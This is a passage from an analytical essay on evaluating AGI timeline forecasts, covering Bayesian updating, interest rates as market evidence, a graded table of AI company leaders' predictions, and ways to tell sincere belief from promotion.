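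A forecaster whose estimate of the yearly chance of AGI stays the same must still lower her probability for a fixed date as years pass without AGI. For example, at the start of 2027 she might give a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that probability must fall to 37%, and if it doesn't arrive in 2028 either, to 21%. Asking her about a fixed date, rather than how many years away AGI is, shows whether she has made this adjustment.

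The likely fall is consistent with the rule against expecting to revise in a known direction. Her estimate has a 79% chance of dropping to 37% during 2027 and a 21% chance of jumping to 100%, which averages to 50%. Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example, in which a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. An observer becomes slightly more confident that he will win after each day without a gaffe, and loses all confidence if he makes one.

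If a forecaster doesn't know the yearly chance of AGI arriving, she should lengthen her forecast as years pass without it. Suppose she is 90% sure that AGI is "near", with a median wait of three years, and gives a 10% chance that it is "far", with a median wait of thirty. Each year without AGI makes "far" more likely.

| Years without AGI | Probability that AGI is "near" | Median remaining wait |
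|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.4 years |
| 6 | 72% | 4.6 years |
| 12 | 43% | 9.9 years |

The chance of six years passing without AGI is 25% if AGI is near and 87% if it is far, so six such years divide the odds in favour of "near" by about 3.5. To keep saying "about three years", a forecaster needs other evidence from those six years that is about 3.5 times as probable if AGI is near as if it is far. After twelve years, she needs evidence that is about 12 times as probable. Rapid progress in AI could be such evidence, and she should be able to name the results that persuaded her and explain why they would have been surprising if AGI were far away.

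### Near-term commitments

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2050 should also disagree about some earlier events. An evaluator can look for something that one of them expects within a year and the other doesn't.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains such a disagreement. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, and a straight line between those points gives about 16% by November 2027. If the Automated Coder arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 50/16, or about 3 to 1 for Kokotajlo, and a reader who had trusted them equally should give Kokotajlo's view 75%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 50/84, or 0.6, and the same reader should give his view 37%. Their forecasts have since moved closer together, so the result will be a weaker test of their current views.

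A missed deadline is often weak evidence against the person who set it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, as Anthropic had predicted. Suppose Anthropic meant a 50% chance. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of Redwood's forecast is only 94/50, or about 1.9. If it does, the ratio in favour of Anthropic's is more than 8. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had also made several predictions about what would happen before then, so that outsiders could judge the forecast earlier and on more evidence.

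*AI 2027* included dated predictions on the way to AGI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published their method and raised the estimate as more data came in.

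If fast progress would have raised a forecaster's probability of an early date, its absence must lower it. Greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and lowered the probability of full automation of AI research before 2028 when it didn't happen. In 2026, new models were evidence for an earlier date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above expectations, but that this meant little by itself because some models are bound to improve by a large jump. When Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations again soon afterwards, chance became a less convincing explanation.

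### Interest rates as an outside check

Forecasters can be coherent, revise sensibly and still be wrong together. Long-term interest rates offer a check from people who mostly don't publish forecasts of AI. The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The term ρ combines impatience with the yearly risk of dying before spending the money. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and g = 2%, r is 3%.

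If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the same formula would give an interest rate of 31%. People who expect to be rich soon want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more and save less, which raises the rate. If they instead expected a 5% yearly risk that AI kills everyone, ρ would rise by five percentage points, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AI would therefore raise interest rates.

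In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument and adds new empirical evidence on how rates respond to expected growth. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) adds that beliefs about transformative AI should affect the prices even of assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US government bonds.

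The formula assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. When they don't, a bond's price reflects an average over the possible futures. A dollar is worth almost nothing after decades of explosive growth, or if nobody is alive to spend it. If such a future has probability p, it lowers the price of a 30-year bond by at most a fraction p, which raises the bond's yearly yield by at most ln(1/(1 − p))/30.

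| Investors' probability of explosive growth or extinction | Largest addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

The additions to interest rates are smaller if AI arrives late in the 30 years and has less time to change the economy. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors as a group weren't 90% sure of transformative AI, but only weak evidence that they gave it less than 25%. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily hide a difference of one percentage point.

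Economists also disagree about whether rates should rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. Growth that brings more of the same goods makes future money less valuable, but new kinds of goods may not. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds decades to her life has a good reason to save for it. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would hold rates down.

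Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that want to be rich when transformative AI arrives because wealth will then bring a strategic advantage. In the model, they accept lower returns from productive capital for that advantage, while interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. The usual link between the interest rate and the return on capital no longer holds, so anyone inferring a probability from bond prices would first need to know which model is right.

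Even with the right model, bond prices reflect only what investors believe, and investors may never have thought seriously about AGI. Those who have may not have enough money to move prices. A person who expects AGI in five years can bet against long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors change their minds while she can still afford to hold the bet. If she expects extinction, she gains only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand, and few banks will lend her much for that. A small group of well-informed believers could be right without having much effect on interest rates.

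Investors might also have considered AGI carefully and reached the wrong answer. Many AI researchers made that mistake about mathematics, and investors have no more experience predicting an event like this. Low interest rates should make a reader less confident in an early date if she thinks investors understand AI, and should hardly affect her view otherwise. The rates that Chow and colleagues cited also date from 2023, before most of the progress that has since led forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

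## What company leaders have predicted and how it turned out

The heads of AI companies state their beliefs about AGI in essays, interviews and speeches. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives reasons both to listen to them and to discount what they say. They know the most about the next generation of systems, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they aren't expert forecasters, they gain from enthusiasm about AI, and their dates have tended to be too early.

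The table below covers Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It also includes Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who has kept the same date for years, and Yann LeCun, who was sceptical of language models while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Many of the quotations come from jessicata's yearly collection of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong. Amodei's March 2025 remarks come from the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes his remarks at Davos that January. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports that Altman gave his latest date to TIME for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Hassabis's latest date is in Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI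 timeline to two to three years* (2026). Some verdicts come from the public website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Strength | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | the first AI agents "join the workforce" | end of 2025 | "may" | missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
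| Altman, 2025 | AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 | "probably" | open |
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI has an internal system it would call AGI | end of 2026 | expects it | open |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | end of 2027 | "will" | open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | "I think" | missed, but true of Anthropic's own code a year later |
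| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "essentially all" code | March 2026 | "may" | missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70% or 80% | open |
| Hassabis, autumn 2024 | AGI | 2034 at the earliest | "as soon as" | open |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | "probably" | open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | late 2028 to late 2029 | expects it | open |
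| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | "probably" | missed |
| Musk, 2025 | digital superintelligence | end of 2026 | "for sure" | open for a few more weeks |
| Musk, October 2025 | xAI's model Grok 5 is AGI | none | 10% | one 10% forecast can't be judged alone |
| Huang, March 2024 | AI does well on every test that people take | March 2029 | a guess | open |
| Legg, 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 50% | open |
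| LeCun, 2022 | a model trained on text won't learn that objects move with the table they stand on | none | "never" | wrong within about a year |

### How sure the speaker sounds

Only two of the 14 statements by the five company heads include a percentage. Gizmodo also quotes Musk as "100%" sure that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans, but that figure leaves no room for error. These are well-known remarks, not a random sample, so the share of all the leaders' statements that include a percentage could be higher or lower.

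Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2025) records Musk's estimate of a 10% chance that Grok 5 would achieve AGI. A few months earlier, he had said that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". The two predictions are consistent only if he was certain that some other system would reach superintelligence by then.

Amodei and Anthropic seem to have expressed the same belief with four different degrees of confidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Three months later, at Davos, he said that it "will" exist by 2026 or 2027. In March 2025, Anthropic cited the essay when it told the American government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, the only official timeline from an AI company that Redwood Research knows of. The same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations,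 a think tank, that it would take two, three or "maybe four years", and that he was 70% or 80% confident. Only this last forecast includes a probability that can be scored. Because it runs to March 2029, it could still prove right if powerful AI has not appeared by the end of 2027, though Anthropic's forecast would have been wrong.

Journalists sometimes drop a speaker's hedge. Amodei said AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Fortune (2025) quoted him correctly in the article, but the caption on his photograph stated the prediction without the hedge.

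A grader can turn such words into probabilities if she chooses the numbers before she knows the results and uses them for everybody. For example, she might read "may" as 40%, "probably" as 70% and "will" as 95%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.90, so the penalty for a failed "will" is more than five times the penalty for a failed "may". Altman's forecast about agents used "may", so it scores better than a 50% forecast (0.25), even though it missed. The numbers are debatable because people use these words differently, but a simple count of hits and misses treats all three words as 100%.

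A prediction that something "could" happen can't be proved wrong. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* still marks a "could be" by Altman as wrong, while conceding that it was equivocal. Leaving such remarks ungraded is fairer, as long as the speaker gets no credit if the event happens. Otherwise, a leader who says "could" about ten things will be credited with a few successes and no failures.

### Amodei's forecast about code

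On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or by 10 September 2025 at the latest. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant and how one measures AI's share of it.

If he meant code in general, he was wrong. According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), AI wrote over 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and about 30% of Microsoft's in April 2025. Both shares would have had to at least triple by September for him to be right.

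Counting lines of code worldwide is also a poor test, because a short program can print millions of useless ones. Readers of jessicata's list suggested counting only code that large companies accept into their products, or only code with economic value, since Amodei was talking about jobs at the time. jessicata marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense".

If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, his prediction came true, but later than he said. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products in the second quarter of 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which put the share for September above 90%. That was 18 months after the forecast, three times as long as his upper estimate.

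Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that the forecast became one about Anthropic only after the deadline had passed. The complaint is fair, because Amodei had spoken of "the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code and hadn't mentioned his own company. A commenter on jessicata's list also doubted that limiting the forecast to Anthropic makes it easier to fulfill. Companies that write routine software might be able to hand more of it to AI than a company doing original research, though Anthropic has more reason than most to use its own product.

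Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as such tasks remained. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but he did not predict that programmers would lose their jobs within the year. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* reports that by January 2026 he had gone further, forecasting that AI would do most of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. Anthropic's 90% figure is not enough to judge that forecast, because software engineers also decide what to build and check the result.

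### One success in five

By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts, counting one as a success and four as failures. The failures were Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's for 2025, Altman's about agents, and a 2016 forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The successful forecast, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

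Only three of the five forecasts came from heads of AI companies, and all three were wrong. That is weak evidence about leaders in general, since someone whose forecasts come true half the time would get three in a row wrong one time in eight.

The one success shows why probabilities matter, because the website counts the gold medal as a hit for Yudkowsky even though he may have thought it unlikely. He had given it a chance of at least 16%, against Christiano's 8%. He deserves credit for being closer, but at 16% his logarithmic score is 1.83, far worse than the 0.69 he would have earned by saying 50%.

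Whether Hinton's forecast failed depends on how it is tested. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better" than them within five years. The website counts the forecast as failed if the number of radiologists keeps growing, and in the United States it rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth makes his advice look bad, but it doesn't settle his claim about ability, because a hospital could employ more radiologists even if software read scans more accurately than they did.

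Partial successes raise a similar problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits earn half a point and 67% if they earn a full point. Two forecasters' records are therefore comparable only if partial hits were scored the same way in both.

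The success rate also depends on when the forecasts are counted, because a forecast with a 2029 deadline can succeed in 2027 but can't fail until 2029. Three of the website's six open forecasts are "on track", including one that AI will pass every human test by 2029, as Huang predicted. If AI reaches those milestones early, the success rate will rise before forecasts that fail at their deadlines can lower it.

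### How late is late

If forecasts are judged only by whether they met their deadline, one that came true a day late counts the same as one that never came true. Todd instead measures how late forecasts came true, and finds that someone who read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's forecast about code, applied to Anthropic, came true at the upper end of that range.

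One can express the delay as a ratio:

delay factor = time the event took ÷ time the forecaster allowed

Amodei's code forecast took 18/6, or 3, times as long as predicted. When someone asked Musk in May 2024 how long it would take to reach AGI, he answered "Next year", which allowed at most about 19 months. More than 30 months have now passed, so his factor is at least 1.6. It is lower than Amodei's only because AGI hasn't arrived and the factor is still growing. Listing the delay so far as a final score would make the worst forecasts look more accurate than they are.

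Multiplying the forecast time by 1 to 3, following Todd's rule, turns Altman's late-August prediction of "by the end of 2026" into a date between December 2026 and August 2027. Hassabis's two to three years becomes a range from late 2028 to late 2035. Todd's rule is based on short forecasts, and nobody knows whether the same factor applies to longer ones. Even if it does, the range for Hassabis is too wide to be of much use.

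### The forecasts people remember

Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated overestimated AI, while Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Both results can be true because the forecasts were chosen differently. Todd looked at a forecasting panel, whose members all answer the same questions, including those who expect little to happen. A collection of striking quotations, like jessicata's, leaves such people out, and jessicata warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from it.

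Selective quotation can make a leader's record look much worse than it is. Suppose a leader makes 30 cautious forecasts, of which 24 come true, and 10 bold ones, of which 2 come true. She is right 65% of the time overall, but if reporters quote only the bold forecasts, her public record will show her right 20% of the time.

Some of the forgotten forecasts underestimated progress. In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. In September 2026, it published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium problem, which was a much larger discovery. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

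Altman has also admitted to underestimating his own industry. In an interview reported by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said that OpenAI worried in early 2025 that its revenue wouldn't keep up with its purchases of computing power, so it branched out into consumer apps and media as insurance. Revenue across the industry then grew faster than anyone had expected, and Altman now thinks the worry sounds absurd. A list of his boldest public statements would leave out this underestimate, even though it affected what the company did.

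Leaders' assessments of their own records need the same care. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he hadn't foreseen the specific direction of progress in code. An error of one or two years is small for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is at least twice as long as the period covered by a forecast of three to six months.

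Sceptics have made bad predictions too, and a list of their boldest claims could look as bad as any list of company leaders'. In 2022, LeCun argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. It is too early to judge his forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away.

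### Dates that move and dates that don't

Hassabis appears to have cut his estimate from ten years to two or three. Converting each statement into calendar dates gives a different impression.

| When Hassabis spoke | Wait | Implied date | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | "as soon as 10 years" | late 2034 or after | |
| January 2025 | three to five years | early 2028 to early 2030 | early 2029 |
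| Early 2026 | three to five years | early 2029 to early 2031 | early 2030 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | spring 2029 |

Nearly all of the change came within a few months around the end of 2024. Part of it may be a change in what he was describing, since "as soon as" gives the earliest plausible date and "probably" suggests a central one. His date then became about a year later because he kept saying "three to five years" as time passed, and in October it returned to roughly where it had been in January 2025. Hunt quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which is true of his estimates during 2026 but not of the whole period since January 2025.

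Legg, by contrast, has kept his date fixed at 2028. In 2025 he remarked that his forecast now meant a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Assuming the same chance each year, a 50% chance by 2028 implied about 4.5% a year when the date was 15 years away, and implies about 21% a year with three years left. Keeping the date has therefore meant giving each remaining year a much higher chance. His forecast is also easier to grade than the others because it gives a probability and a fixed date.

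### Changes in what counts as AGI

Between 2024 and 2025, Musk made his milestone harder but moved the deadline by only a year. He first predicted AI "smarter than any single human", and then a superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything". An AI that was better overall than any one person but worse than specialists at some things could arguably meet the first description, though it would not meet the second.

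Hassabis has consistently set a high bar for AGI. In October 2026 he defined it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In 2025 he had proposed testing whether a system could invent new scientific conjectures, for example by coming up with relativity using only what Einstein knew at the time. AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem doesn't pass that test, because people had posed the problem.

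Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is less demanding than it sounds. A reader of jessicata's list pointed out that the definition requires the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner, but only on tasks that take hours, days or perhaps weeks. Discoveries that win the prize usually take years, so someone who expects them in 2027 because of Anthropic's forecast expects more than the company predicted.

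Altman has come closest to claiming that AGI has arrived. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. According to 龙, in 2026 he called AGI very close and said that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July he said humanity had already entered the singularity, a period of runaway technological change, and that it had no single tipping point. Without a tipping point, no observation could show that he was wrong, so this claim can't be graded.

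OpenAI's goals for automating research are more specific. The Decoder reported that the company aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. OpenAI had also aimed for a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and Altman said in August 2026 that the model Astra had reached that level, according to Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026). OpenAI may have met this goal on time, but it both chose the target and judged the result. A goal also isn't necessarily a forecast, because a company can set one it expects to miss.

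Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a system it calls AGI by the end of 2026, so OpenAI will also judge whether he was right. He told TIME that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called that "very AGI-like". The company's charter sets a different test, the ability to do most economically valuable work, which a model could fail even if it made important inventions. In another interview, published the same day in 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman said he had misjudged several things and that AI was changing the world more slowly than he had thought. This is consistent with his prediction, since an internal system may exist long before it affects the economy.

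An evaluator should therefore judge Altman's forecast by estimating both the probability that OpenAI will say it has AGI by 31 December and the lower probability that outside examiners would agree that the system meets the charter's definition. eWeek also reports that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards. If the year ends without AGI, the pause may be part of the reason, but the forecast would still count as a miss because, as reported, it made no exception for delays.

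## Telling sincere belief from promotion

When the head of an AI company says that AGI is three years away, a listener can ask separately whether the speaker believes it, has good reasons to believe it, and is right. The speaker may sincerely believe it out of wishful thinking, or may say it only to raise money and still turn out to be right.

A company leader's sincerity should affect a listener's AGI forecast less than one might expect, though most arguments about leaders are about whether they are sincere. Suppose a leader says AGI will arrive by the end of 2029. A listener would put the probability at 30% if she knew the leader believed this, and at 20% if she knew the leader didn't. If she is 60% sure that the leader is sincere, her probability is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%. Becoming 86% sure would raise it only to about 29%. Sincerity matters more for other decisions, such as whether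 to trust the company's promises about safety.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker wants her to believe something slightly different from the truth.

Suppose a leader knows how long the wait for AGI will be, and the listener thinks any wait from 0 to 20 years is equally likely. The leader wants her to believe that the wait is two years shorter than it is. If she believed exact figures, every leader would subtract two years. If she added two years to correct for this, they would subtract four. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the most she can learn is whether the wait is shorter or longer than 14 years. When she hears "near" she expects 7 years on average,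 and when she hears "far" she expects 17. A leader who knows that the wait is 14 years wants her to believe 12, which is midway between 7 and 17, so either word serves him equally well. A leader who knows that the wait is shorter prefers "near". She therefore learns no more from "three years" than from "near". If leaders wanted to shift her belief by five years or more, she could learn nothing from them.

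Real leaders do lose some credibility when they make a false prediction and the deadline passes. Suppose that 90% of leaders who believe AGI is three years away would say so, and that 60% of those who don't believe it would say so anyway because it is good for business. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so a listener who started at 50% should now be 60% sure that the speaker believes it. If 30% of believers and only 5% of non-believers would make some other statement, the ratio is 6, and the same listener should be 86% sure after hearing it. The second statement is much stronger evidence of belief, even though most believers never make it.

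Repeating a forecast in ten interviews adds little evidence that a leader believes it, because a leader who had a reason to exaggerate in the first interview had the same reason in the other nine. If the interviews were ten independent pieces of evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the listener would be 98% sure the leader was sincere.

### Incentives in both directions

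Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money, because investors will pay more for a share of a business that may soon do much of the world's work. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Such predictions also attract researchers who want to work on AGI, and they give a company's leader influence with governments that want to know what is coming.

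Company leaders also have incentives to speak cautiously. A government that expects AGI in three years may restrict the companies building it, and a leader who has called a technology dangerous will find it harder to claim ignorance in court after an accident. The public may also turn hostile. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

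People who give late dates have interests too. Jensen Huang's company sells chips, and a slowdown in AI would reduce its sales. Yann LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Such incentives change how often a non-believer would make the same statement, which is the 60% in the example, but they don't make the forecasts wrong. By the same logic, a statement that hurts the speaker deserves extra weight, as when the head of a company that needs capital says that progress has been slower than expected.

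### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics including Huang accuse Dario Amodei of "doom marketing", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). A warning that AI may soon escape human control also advertises how capable the product is. It can lead to rules that only large companies can afford, or to a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* points out that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but concludes that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere because they have worried about uncontrolled AI for years.

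Amodei gives a similar defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he recalls working on AI risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company's warnings and support for regulation bring accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering is better evidence against the charge that warnings about AI are promotion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If warnings attracted investors, one would expect to find the most dramatic ones in the prospectus. Warnings could still win influence in Washington, where Amodei's essays have a more receptive audience.

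Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. These positions are compatible because a leader can sincerely fear AI and also find a policy easier to support when it helps the company.

### Statements made before there was a stake

A forecast is more likely to be sincere if the speaker made it before having anything to sell. Around 2000, about ten years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg was predicting AGI in the late 2020s, and his date has hardly changed since. He therefore didn't invent it to attract DeepMind's investors. He may have founded the company because of the forecast, though, so the early statement is evidence that he believes it, but not that his belief is independent of his business.

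Other early statements warn of danger but give no dates. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. These writings make it harder to argue that the two men adopted their concerns as advertising, but they do not show that either man sincerely believes AGI will arrive in the 2020s.

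### Different audiences and private messages

A leader who told investors that AGI was near and regulators that it was far off would be misleading at least one of them. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the American government roughly the same date that Amodei had been giving the public, which is mildly reassuring. The consistency would be more reassuring if predicting an early date had been likely to hurt the company's standing with the government. But a company that wanted official support, or limits on chip exports to China, could benefit from telling both the government and the public that AGI was near.

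Leaders' actions can also conflict with their public statements. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Earlier that month, he had incorporated xAI, which would train such systems. He may have thought that AI was dangerous and that he should build it himself if others wouldn't stop, but the letter alone would have given a misleading impression of his plans.

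Messages that people never expected to become public avoid some of these problems. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that within three years AI should prove a long-standing theorem and robotics should be "completely solved". He thought that in as little as four years there would be enough computing power for an overnight experiment to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm, he wrote, might take another two to four years.

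The email shows that short timelines weren't just claims made for the press. It also shows how wrong a leading researcher's private forecast could be, since robotics wasn't solved by 2020. Musk, who received the email, was OpenAI's main donor, so even this message could have been partly meant to secure funding.

An email from September 2017 is stronger evidence. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. In the same message, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They had little to gain by pretending to have these worries, because raising them put a deal they wanted at risk. They evidently took AGI seriously, and they weren't sure Altman was pursuing it for the same reasons they were.

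The messages made public through lawsuits are a selective sample. Each side looks for documents that embarrass the other, and OpenAI published some of the emails itself to answer Musk's complaint. Both flattering and unflattering messages are probably missing.

### Bets

A bet makes a false statement expensive if the stake is large enough. In 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, the AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Other people raised the offer to $500,000, but Musk didn't take it. In 2024, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. Musk didn't take that bet either, and Marcus would have won it. But Musk's refusals are weak evidence of what he believes, because he has hundreds of billions of dollars and doesn't need the money, and he may not want to give a critic publicity.

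Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving the company, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 20/22, or 91%, sure of winning to take Brundage's side. Brundage may also have valued the publicity or the chance to make his forecast precise, so his real probability could be lower.

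Someone who makes an ordinary bet that AI will end the world can't collect if they're right. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't destroyed the world by 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. A person with no fear of AI might accept those terms just to borrow money, so only a much larger loan at a higher rate would be convincing evidence of sincere belief.

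### Giving something up

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was a more expensive signal than any of these bets. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take such shares from former employees, but he didn't know that when he decided. His AGI dates remained early after he no longer needed to promote OpenAI. He now leads an organisation known for early dates, which gives him a new incentive to predict them, but that can't explain why he was willing to give up the money.

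Companies can also signal sincere belief by giving something up. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that this is a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter adds that moving researchers to safety work is another sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others.

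The immediate financial cost was probably modest. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion over six weeks, and the company kept selling its existing models. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Even at the valuation of almost $1 trillion that Fortune reported in June, that rise was worth about $70 billion.

If investors reward a pause, a leader who saw no danger might also announce one. But the delay may not have caused the rise in Anthropic's shares, because rumours that the company had used AI to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend. Sincerity also depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it made the decision, and it couldn't have been sure that its shares would rise. The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Amodei believes the danger is near. It is weaker evidence about when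 he expects AGI, because a company might also delay a model that could help criminals even if it thought the model was far from AGI.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

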